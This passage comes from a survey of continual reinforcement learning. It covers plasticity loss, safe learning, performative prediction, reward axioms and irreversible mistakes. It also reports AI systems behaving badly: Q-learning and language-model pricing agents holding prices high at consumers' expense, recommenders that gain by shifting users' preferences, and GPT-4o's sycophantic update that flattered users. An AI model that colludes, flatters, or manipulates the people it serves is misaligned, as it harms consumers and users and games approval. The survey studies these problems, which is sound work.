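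In Forager, Tang and colleagues' testbed, an agent gathers mushrooms on a grid and sees only the nearby squares. One task has two regions that look alike. At first, only the purple mushrooms in one region are worth collecting. Then, without warning, only the yellow mushrooms in the other region are worth collecting, and the rewards keep changing this way. They tested PPO and DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Over 10 million steps, PPO got much worse with repeated switches, while DQN got only slightly worse.

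They also froze copies of both agents after 5 million steps. The frozen agents did worse than those that kept learning, because they could collect mushrooms effectively only in the region that had been worthwhile when they were frozen. This test checks directly whether an agent still benefits from learning. However, Abel and colleagues' definition requires that every fixed policy fail, and the test shows only that a particular frozen policy does.

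Several remedies for plasticity loss helped PPO or DQN, but only one, which pulls the weights towards their initial values, helped both. None brought either agent close to an idealized searcher that could see the whole world. Giving PPO memory helped more. With a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, it came very close to the searcher and lost no plasticity. It still did worse when frozen, so it was using both memory and continued learning. In this task, at least, much of the apparent failure to relearn came from missing information.

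Memory was not enough in a harder version, in which a species dies out once the agent has eaten 10,000 of its mushrooms and a new species replaces it. The agents did not lose plasticity, but none beat a program that knew the current rewards and ran a simple search of the visible squares.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh et al., 2026) uses a richer world based on the online game Agar.io. The player is a cell that grows by absorbing food and smaller cells while avoiding larger ones. The rules are fixed, but the player's situation changes as it grows. Its view zooms out and it slows down, so a cell of mass 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new cell of mass 25. Unlike most benchmarks, the game never restarts. If a larger cell eats the player, the player returns as a small cell in the same world, and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained.

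DQN, PPO and a third standard algorithm all failed to learn the full game in 160 million frames. In an easier version with more food, PPO learned a reasonable policy. Copies of the policy that were frozen after 32 and 48 million steps, so that they stopped learning, did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed. A frozen policy kept working when there were four opponents instead of eight, so the need for continued learning depended on how complicated the world was.

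Continued learning did not guarantee success either. In the easier version, PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames, even while it was still learning. Three remedies for plasticity loss prevented this decline, but none achieved strong performance. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main difficulties are exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a much later reward.

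Tuning is also a problem in both testbeds. Researchers normally choose settings such as the learning rate by trying them over a complete run, but an agent that never stops learning has no complete run. Tang and colleagues tuned their agents on the first 10% of the run, and Mohamed and colleagues reused settings from a shorter and simpler game.

### Staying safe while learning

An agent that keeps learning can forget how to act safely as well as how to do its job. Coursey and colleagues tested this with three simulated robots. Two walked under a speed limit, losing legs and regaining them every million steps. The third was a robotic arm that closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, with a coffee mug in the way. The researchers measured the arm's safety by how far it tipped the mug.

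They compared eight methods, including CPO, which is designed to respect safety limits, and PPO with EWC, which is designed to prevent forgetting. Their own method, Safe EWC, combines the two aims by subtracting five times the safety cost from the reward. For the robotic arm, four of the methods gave these averages:

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
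| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Forgetting is the drop in success when the arm returns to a task, relative to how much it had improved on that task. Protecting old skills without regard to safety led to the highest safety cost in the table. CPO reduced the cost, but the arm forgot the most under it. Safe EWC had the best combination of safety and forgetting, but this may be because the arm seldom completed a task, and so had few skills to forget and few chances to knock things over. Another safety method had an even lower cost, but with it the arm completed only 1% of its tasks.

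CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. The arm may just not have learned to push the button safely yet. But the cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, which is better evidence of forgetting.

Coursey and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between safety and remembering, but their other results suggest that its strength depends on the task and the method. On the two-legged robot, Safe EWC had a safety cost of 393, compared with 6,423 for PPO with EWC. It also forgot less, and its reward was only about a fifth lower. One of the ordinary safety methods forgot no more than PPO did. The exact rankings are uncertain because each method had only five runs and the cost varied greatly on the arm's tasks.

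The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in many real uses. The methods could use information about when the task changed, and the safety limits applied only on average. A controller for a rocket engine might have to stay within its limits at every moment, including just after an unannounced change.

### Large language models

In 2024, Dohare and colleagues cited large language models as an example of systems whose developers freeze the weights before release. Continuing to train on new data usually gave those data too much or too little influence compared with the old data. The common alternative was to train a new network from scratch on all the data, which could cost millions of dollars for a large model. Dohare and colleagues could not test such models for loss of plasticity because a systematic study takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training one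 network.

The 2025 and 2026 experiments with Forager, Agar.io and the safety benchmarks also used much smaller networks. As of late 2026, they have not shown whether any of these remedies would let a large language model keep learning from experience indefinitely, or whether it would retain its safety training if it did.

In systems like those Run and Ding surveyed, new experience goes only into a stored record, so it can't overwrite the weights or make them harder to train.

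## Environments that respond to the learner

An agent that keeps learning also keeps changing its behaviour, and its environment may change in response. Most of the methods described so far assume that the environment would change in the same way whatever the learner did. This assumption fails under induced change, which is change caused by the learner's behaviour (Khetarpal and colleagues call it "active" change). Even a large amount of accurate data can then be misleading.

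### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated from past data may fail when the government changes its policy, because people will change their behaviour in response. The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Unemployment had often been low when inflation was high. But if inflation reduces unemployment only by surprising firms and workers, a policy of accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment will stop working once they expect it.

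The courier's firm makes the same mistake if it estimates from its records that route B is punctual with probability 0.8, sends its whole fleet that way and clogs the route. The estimate was correct under the old policy, when few vans used route B. Ten times as much data from that policy would only have made the firm more confident in it.

Economists who accepted the critique tried to build models from people's goals and constraints, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. This approach works for drivers who always want the fastest route, but not if the policy changes what people want.

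### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same problem in machine learning. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the parameters of a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that result when people act on its predictions. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data that it brings about:

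PR(θ) = average of loss(z,θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best model for the data it produces, if those data are held fixed, so retraining it on them gives the same model.

Suppose an app forecasts that route A will take θ minutes. The longer the forecast, the more drivers avoid the route, so the actual time is shorter. Each week the app's developers replace the forecast with the average time they observed in the previous week. If drivers respond mildly, the average time is 30 − 0.5θ. If they respond strongly, it is 50 − 1.5θ. A forecast of 20 minutes is stable in both cases, but the results differ if the first forecast is 22:

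| Forecast | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22 | 22 |
| After 1 retraining | 19 | 17 |
| After 2 | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| After 3 | 19.75 | 13.25 |
| After 4 | 20.1 | 30.1 |

With the mild response, each retraining halves the forecast's distance from 20. With the strong response, each retraining multiplies that distance by 1.5, so the forecasts swing more and more widely until some limit on the roads stops them.

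Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in θ, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the data must shift by less than 1 per unit of change in θ. Only the mild response satisfies this condition. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped.

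A lower learning rate can help. If the developers move the forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest average, its distance from 20 shrinks by a quarter with each update, even with the strong response. This works because drivers push the outcome in the opposite direction to the forecast. If a forecast is self-fulfilling and the outcome moves more than the forecast, a lower rate only slows the divergence.

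### Stable and optimal predictions

In the traffic example, the stable forecast is also optimal if the random variation in journey times is always the same. Stable and optimal predictions differ when a prediction also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin example, which can be restated as a deliberately exaggerated example about a bank.

Half of the bank's borrowers are high-risk and half are low-risk. The default rates are

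high-risk: 0.7 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.5)

low-risk: 0.3 + 0.25 × (forecast − 0.5)

The bank may only choose forecasts that are equally far above and below 0.5. Its two solutions are:

| | High-risk: forecast, actual | Low-risk: forecast, actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 77%, 77% | 23%, 23% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 80% | 10%, 20% | 0.170 |

The optimal forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points, yet their average error is lower. When the bank exaggerates the difference in risk between borrowers, more high-risk borrowers default and fewer low-risk borrowers do, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. The forecasts are optimal only in that they minimize the bank's prediction error, and they leave high-risk borrowers worse off.

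Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is sufficiently curved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the two can otherwise be far apart, and develops methods for minimizing the performative risk directly. A designer using these methods should check whether the lower error comes from better predictions or from people becoming more predictable.

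The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Drivers who slowly learn to distrust the app would violate this assumption, as would any environment that contains other learners.

### When the opponent also learns

Suppose two shops each charge a high or a low price every day. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper shop earns 4 and the other earns 0. Against a rival that charges the high price on 90% of days, a high price earns 2.7 on average and a low price earns 3.7. If the rival learns to charge the low price on 90% of days, these averages fall to 0.3 and 1.3.

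Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges assumes that the rules generating the learner's experience don't change. In this market, older experience reflects how the rival used to behave. The values the first shop is trying to learn keep changing, partly in response to its own prices. If the rival stopped learning and followed a fixed rule, the theorem would apply, provided the state included everything the rule depended on.

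In principle, the first shop could restore fixed rules by including the rival's entire Q-table in the state. But it can't see that table, and the enlarged state would be far too big to learn about. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, note that no general convergence results exist for Q-learning in games. Learners may still converge in practice, so the researchers tested this with simulations.

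### Pricing algorithms

In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47 to slightly above the monopoly price of about 1.93. When both charge the competitive price, neither can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, while their combined profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price.

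Each firm used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each firm's Q-table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Both firms chose prices at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended when neither firm's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

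Nearly all sessions converged, and the firms settled on prices well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. On a scale where competitive profit is 0% and monopoly profit is 100%, average profit was between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning rate and the amount of exploration. At the most closely studied settings, it was 85% for two firms, 64% for three and 56% for four.

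To economists, collusion means that firms keep prices high because each would be punished for undercutting the others, so high prices alone do not show it. Calvano and colleagues tested for this by forcing one trained firm to cut its price for a single round. When both prices had been 1.78, the other firm cut its own to about 1.54 in response, and prices usually recovered within 5 to 7 rounds. The forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that future punishment mattered little, the profit gain fell to 16%. They concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude.

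### Objections to the pricing results

In the middle of the range of settings, learning took about 850,000 rounds, or eight years if firms change prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation. But when they paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not completely.

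The result also depends on how the algorithms explore and what they observe. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites evidence that Q-learning firms do not collude if they keep exploring enough, and adds that nobody has shown that Q-learning is widely used in real pricing. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that algorithms that learn only from the prices they actually charge can sustain prices close to the monopoly level, while those that also calculate what other prices would have earned set competitive prices.

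The high prices might therefore result from a failure to learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning firms in the same market, then stopped the learning and examined the resulting strategies. They reproduced the main findings. Prices were about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

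However, other tests gave little sign of a punishment strategy:

- When the researchers forced one firm to raise its price, the other responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. A firm that punished every departure from the usual price might do this too, but it is an odd way to discourage undercutting.
- In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same long-run pattern from all 225 states. The recovery after a forced cut would therefore have followed any disturbance.
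- Against the trained rival's fixed strategy, the best possible plan earned 17.5% more on average than the strategy that the firm had learned.
- When the researchers paired firms from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

They conclude that the firms keep prices high because they no longer try more profitable alternatives. When exploration fades, each firm stops collecting the evidence that would correct its beliefs, like the courier who never tries the good route.

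This is strong evidence against the claim that the algorithms make undercutting unprofitable in general. It is harder to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that in about half of their sessions both firms were playing a best response to each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair. They attribute the difference to the earlier test, which they say considered only single departures from a firm's strategy, while theirs allowed a whole new plan. But Calvano and colleagues describe their own test as a comparison with the best response, so this may not be the full explanation. Training also differed. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the best plan earned only 10.4% more.

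Consumers pay the high prices in either case, but the cause affects how a regulator could detect the problem. *Learning to Charge More* describes Q-learning firms that lock in high prices without punishment, so a test for punishment would miss them.

Evidence from real markets is less detailed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is consistent with the algorithms responding to each other, but it does not show whether or how they were learning.

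### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster. Fish and colleagues found in 2024, according to Lee, that GPT-4 agents told only to maximize long-run profit quickly set prices above the competitive level in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market. Lee extended this to four firms, using small, inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. With their parameters fixed, the models could adapt only through a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes they had written in the previous round.

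The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. In markets where all four firms used the same model, the last 50 of 200 rounds gave these results:

| Model family | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because most of its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. The negative figure is therefore not a sign of competition.

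Claude's prices typically settled within 10 to 15 rounds, so the objection about learning time does not apply. But the firms in these markets rarely punished undercutting either. After round 30, Claude responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 18% of the time, and Gemini 22%. Their opening prices seem to matter more. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, and in most runs prices then fell for a while before settling. Four of the Gemini runs settled at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half of its competitive profit.

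Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The average profit gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across uniform ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gain was only 2% in the market with one firm from each family. When Gemini shared a market with Claude or DeepSeek, it kept prices high but earned less than its rivals, which charged slightly less and attracted more customers.

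Lee tested one market and one set of instructions, with the models' reasoning set to the minimum. Larger models that reason at length might undercut more often or collude more deliberately.

### When people's preferences change

A learner can also change the people it serves. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger and colleagues consider a recommendation system that its developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can improve its accuracy by learning what its users like, or by changing which users it has or how they behave. Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. The bank that made its borrowers more predictable is an example.

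Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden when it does not affect the learner's behaviour. Suppose a recommender shows one item a day. The user clicks on calm items with probability 0.6 and on sensational ones with probability 0.5. But once the user has seen one sensational item, the probability of clicking on sensational items rises permanently to 0.9.

A recommender with a discount factor of 0 maximizes only today's clicks, so it shows the calm item. With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing calm items is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, while switching to sensational ones is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. Switching is worth more whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.25. Krueger and colleagues warn that changing the learning algorithm or training regime can reveal a hidden incentive in this way, even if the designer made the change for other reasons.

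A short horizon protects only partially. If the short-sighted recommender shows a sensational item once while exploring, the user still changes, and the recommender then learns to show more sensational items.

### Whose preferences count

Whether this change is bad for the user depends on which preferences one uses to judge it. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function, so the question cannot arise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible preferences θ. The reward for moving from state s to state s' after action a is

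R_θ(s,a,s')

The same event can therefore have different rewards under different preferences, and the system's actions can influence which preferences the person will have.

Suppose the user originally values a week of calm items at 6 and a week of sensational ones at 2. After the change, the user values them at 1 and 10. Ignoring the transition, the two policies compare as follows:

| Preferences used | Keep showing calm items | Change the user, then show sensational items |
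|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 2 |
| Changed | 1 | 10 |
| Those held at the time | 6 | 10 |

A system that adds up ratings as they arrive uses the last row, so it favours changing the user even if its designers never considered the question. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

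The case for judging a system by the user's original preferences is that the user's later approval is weak evidence when the system produced it. But always applying this standard would also count against a teacher whose students come to love difficult books, or a treatment that frees someone from an addiction. Most people would accept some influences on their preferences and reject others, depending on whether the influence gave them better information or exploited a weakness. The reward doesn't record this difference, so a designer has to specify it separately.

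### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model became more likely to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. In some cases, its memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

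The checks before release did not prevent this. The new model did well on the standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data. The trial had relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing that approval was the problem. The rollout finished on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

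The case is good evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour developers do not want, but weaker evidence of preference shift. OpenAI's account does not report whether users' views or preferences changed, and the model learned in separate training runs between releases, not continuously during conversations. The explanation is also the company's own early assessment and does not measure how much each change contributed.

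OpenAI has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and described sycophancy as an industry-wide problem. One suggested that targeted measures might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would require bigger changes to how developers train models.

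OpenAI said in its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This could discourage flattery that users later regret. But a longer horizon also made it worthwhile for the recommender to change its user, so long-term satisfaction is a safe target only if the system can't raise it by changing what satisfies people.

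## What these models assume about rational agency

So far, reward has been a number that a designer supplies, and the question has been how well a learner collects it. Many researchers also treat reinforcement learning as an account of rationality itself, on which a rational agent is one that learns to maximize its expected cumulative reward. The argument for this account needs five premises:

1. A reward can express any goal.
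2. The agent's preferences over time are stable, so it will still want to carry out tomorrow what it plans today.
3. The truth about the environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers.
4. The agent can recover from its mistakes, so it can afford to learn by making them.
5. Learning ends in a solution, a policy that the agent has no reason to change.

Few researchers would defend all five assumptions without qualification, but the field's theorems rely on different combinations of them. Watkins and Dayan's proof, for example, requires a learner that can try every action in every state repeatedly.

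### Goals as rewards

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single number can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They start from preferences, not rewards. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The ranking must satisfy five axioms:

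- **Completeness.** For any lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for any third lottery C and any probability p between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some p makes the mixture pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B.
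- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Let x be one step of experience. Putting x before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(x) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They guarantee that each history has a utility u, and that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. One could then define the reward for a step as the utility it adds. But that amount might depend on everything that happened before, and an agent with limited memory might not be able to compute it.

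The fifth axiom solves this problem. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(x) and a discount γ(x) such that

u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x)u(h)

The reward now depends only on the latest step, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

Suppose a firm wants its courier to alternate between two routes, so it prefers route B after a trip on route A, and route A after a trip on route B. No reward for single trips can express this, because under the fifth axiom an earlier step can weaken the preference between later ones but never reverse it. But if the state includes the previous route, the firm can reward a change of route. Whether a goal fits the hypothesis therefore depends partly on what counts as the state, and so does whether an environment is non-stationary.

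The theorem shows which goals a reward can express. It does not establish whether these include every reasonable goal, so it neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis.

### Goals that do not fit

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. They ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale, and they mention that happiness and justice may not be comparable at all.

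Incomparability differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs should accept whichever one adds a small bonus, but someone who finds them incomparable may be just as undecided after the bonus, and no single reward can represent that. People who have to choose may pick an option without judging it to be at least as good as the other, so their choice may not reveal a ranking, though a defender of these models could argue that it does.

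*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) applies the objection to biology. Species in different niches do not compete on a common scale, so evolution does not rank them completely. This is a good reason not to describe evolution as maximizing a reward, but it does not show that any individual organism has incomplete preferences, because organisms do not have to choose between their own way of life and that of another species.

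Goals with limits conflict more clearly with independence, which requires that mixing two options equally with the same third option not reverse the preference between them. Suppose the firm wants as many punctual parcels as possible but will accept an average of at most one speeding fine a week. Driving fast delivers 100 punctual parcels a week and brings two fines, while driving slowly delivers 70 and brings none. The firm must prefer slow driving because fast driving exceeds the limit. Mixing slow driving with itself changes nothing, but alternating fast and slow weeks delivers an average of 85 punctual parcels a week with one fine, which is within the limit. The firm therefore prefers the mix that includes fast driving, which reverses its original preference.

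Deducting parcels from the courier's total for each fine does not reproduce this goal. If the deduction is less than 15 parcels, driving fast every week is best, and if it is more, driving slowly every week is best. At exactly 15, every mixture of fast and slow weeks is equally good, so the courier has no reason to stop at half.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that an animal's needs have this form, because variables such as body temperature have lethal limits. But the violation arises only when the limit applies to an average. A lethal limit applies to what actually happens, and a reward can represent it if the animal receives no reward after it dies.

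Attitudes to risk can also violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais made this point in 1953 with two choices, which in one version are:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

Many people prefer the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. But the two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The independence axiom requires people to ignore what the options share, so no utility function for money can produce both preferences. Ordinary risk aversion is consistent with the axiom, because utility can rise more slowly as a person gets richer.

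A reward can express some risk-averse goals if the state includes more of the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it will choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. No reward based on the latest step alone can produce this behaviour, but one that also depends on the first result can.

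The theorem assumes one fixed ranking, but goals change. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out that a deployed system's owners may change their priorities and regulators may change the rules. A designer can again include the change in the state, for example by rewarding the system for doing whatever its owner currently asks. But the system may then earn more reward by influencing what the owner asks for, just as a recommender can by changing its users' tastes.

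### Preferences over time

An agent that plans ahead relies on its later self to carry out the plan. Suppose the courier can have a bonus of $10 on one day or $12 the day after. With a constant daily discount factor of 0.9, the later bonus is worth 12 × 0.9/10 = 1.08 times as much as the earlier one, however far away the two days are. The courier therefore plans to wait and keeps to that plan when the first day arrives.

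Now suppose the courier divides the value of each bonus by 1 + 0.25 × (days until it arrives). This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often fit to human choices. The values are:

| | $10 on the earlier day | $12 the day after | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days ahead | 1.18 | 1.37 | Wait |
| On the earlier day | 10.00 | 9.60 | Take the $10 |

The courier plans to wait for the $12 but takes the $10 when the day comes, without having learned anything new. A trader could exploit this. A month ahead, the courier would pay a small fee to exchange the $10 for the later $12, and on the day would pay up to 40 cents to exchange it back, ending up with the original $10 less two fees. The Bellman equation also fails to describe such a courier, because it assumes that the agent will rank the options tomorrow as it does today.

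The fifth axiom rules out this reversal by requiring that a shared delay never reverse a preference. But the discount, γ(x), need not be constant. If γ(x) is always 1, the agent maximizes total or average reward. If it is a constant below 1, the result is ordinary discounting, and if it drops to 0 at certain steps, experience divides into separate episodes. Bowling and colleagues cite an argument by Silviu Pitis that a fixed discount cannot capture all the preferences people might consider rational. Rationality therefore seems to require consistency over time, and constant discounting is only the simplest way to achieve it.

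An agent can also look inconsistent because it is learning. Suppose the courier does not discount, but thinks the firm is equally likely to be sound or to have a 50% chance of going bankrupt each day. Tomorrow's $12 is then worth 12 × 0.75 = $9, so the courier takes $10 today. For bonuses 30 and 31 days ahead, the courier prefers the $12, because an unsound firm will almost certainly have failed by then, so the extra day adds almost no risk. The courier would make the same two choices under hyperbolic discounting. But if the firm survives for 30 days, this courier will conclude that it is sound and wait as planned. An experimenter who saw only the two initial choices could not tell the learner from the inconsistent courier.

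Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that a consistent agent cannot go on adapting indefinitely, because consistency prevents new information from changing its mind about which of two options is riskier. The usual formal condition for consistency is weaker. It requires only that if the agent will consider X no riskier than Y whatever it learns tomorrow, it must already consider X no riskier today. A courier who avoids a bridge until engineers declare it safe meets this condition, even though the new information changes the courier's mind.

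### Small worlds and large worlds

The best-known justification for Bayesian decision-making comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it had a probability for every state of the world and a utility for every outcome. He compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", since the agent has to consider every possible state and the consequences of every plan before it acts. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, and he recommended the method only for suitably small worlds.

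Realizability is related to the small-world condition, but an agent can satisfy either one without the other. A world is small if the agent can list the possibilities and work through them, while realizability requires only that the list include the true one. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every computable environment, so it satisfies realizability in any computable world. But Lewandowski and colleagues note that AIXI itself is not computable. Practical agents consider fewer possibilities and may leave out the true one.

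More data may then make the agent more confident in a false belief. Suppose a courier can take a route with a known on-time probability of 0.7 or a new one, and is certain that the new route's probability is either 0.8 or 0.3. In fact it is 0.6. If the courier takes the new route 100 times and 60 parcels arrive on time, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by about 6,200. The courier will probably stay on the new route forever, growing more certain that its probability is 0.8, while an average of 0.1 fewer parcels a day arrive on time than on the old route.

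The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often work better in large worlds, and that saving effort is only one reason. A complicated method must estimate more quantities, so it may fit random variation in a small sample. Suppose on-time probabilities across the city average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between routes, and the courier has made five deliveries on each route. Estimating each route from its own five results gives an average squared error of 0.046, while using 0.6 for every route gives 0.01. The separate estimates become more accurate only after 23 deliveries per route, and if the roads change often, the courier may never have 23 results that are still relevant.

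In a well-known example from investment, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal reported in 2009 that none of 14 more elaborate methods consistently beat dividing money equally among the available assets. For 25 assets, they estimated that the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better.

Bayesians reply that it is never best to ignore information. In the courier's case, a Bayesian would combine each route's results with the city average, giving the results a weight of about 0.18. This gives an average squared error of about 0.008, lower than either alternative. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved that two popular rules of thumb are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, and less extreme priors did better in their simulations.

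This reply explains why simple rules can work, but it relies on a suitable prior. The weight of 0.18 is right only if routes differ by about 0.1. After a rule succeeds, a Bayesian can usually find a prior that justifies it, but that does not help someone who must choose a method beforehand. Advocates of simple rules have the same difficulty, since each rule works only in some environments.

Hamidi and Deacon suggest that organisms cope with possibilities that nobody has listed by producing many different behaviours and keeping those that work well enough. They connect this with the economist Herbert Simon's view that organisms "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result, rather than optimize. Evolution can work this way partly because it continues despite the loss of the many organisms that fail, whereas a single agent that tries unfamiliar behaviours puts itself at risk.

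### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment called "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts with two possible actions. One leads to a place where the reward is always high, and the other to a place where it is always low. The agent can never leave either place.

Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and that an agent with no prior information takes the first action with probability p. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T. If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is pT. The larger value is at least T/2, so no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. After one step the agent knows which action leads to Heaven but can no longer switch, whereas a courier who tries the wrong route loses one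 parcel and can switch the next day.

A more modest aim is asymptotic optimality. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0 as the history h grows

Here V^π(h) is the value of the agent's policy after history h, and V\*(h) is the best value any policy could achieve from the same point. An agent stuck in Hell passes this test because no policy could do better from there. To have low regret, it would need to do as well as was possible from the start.

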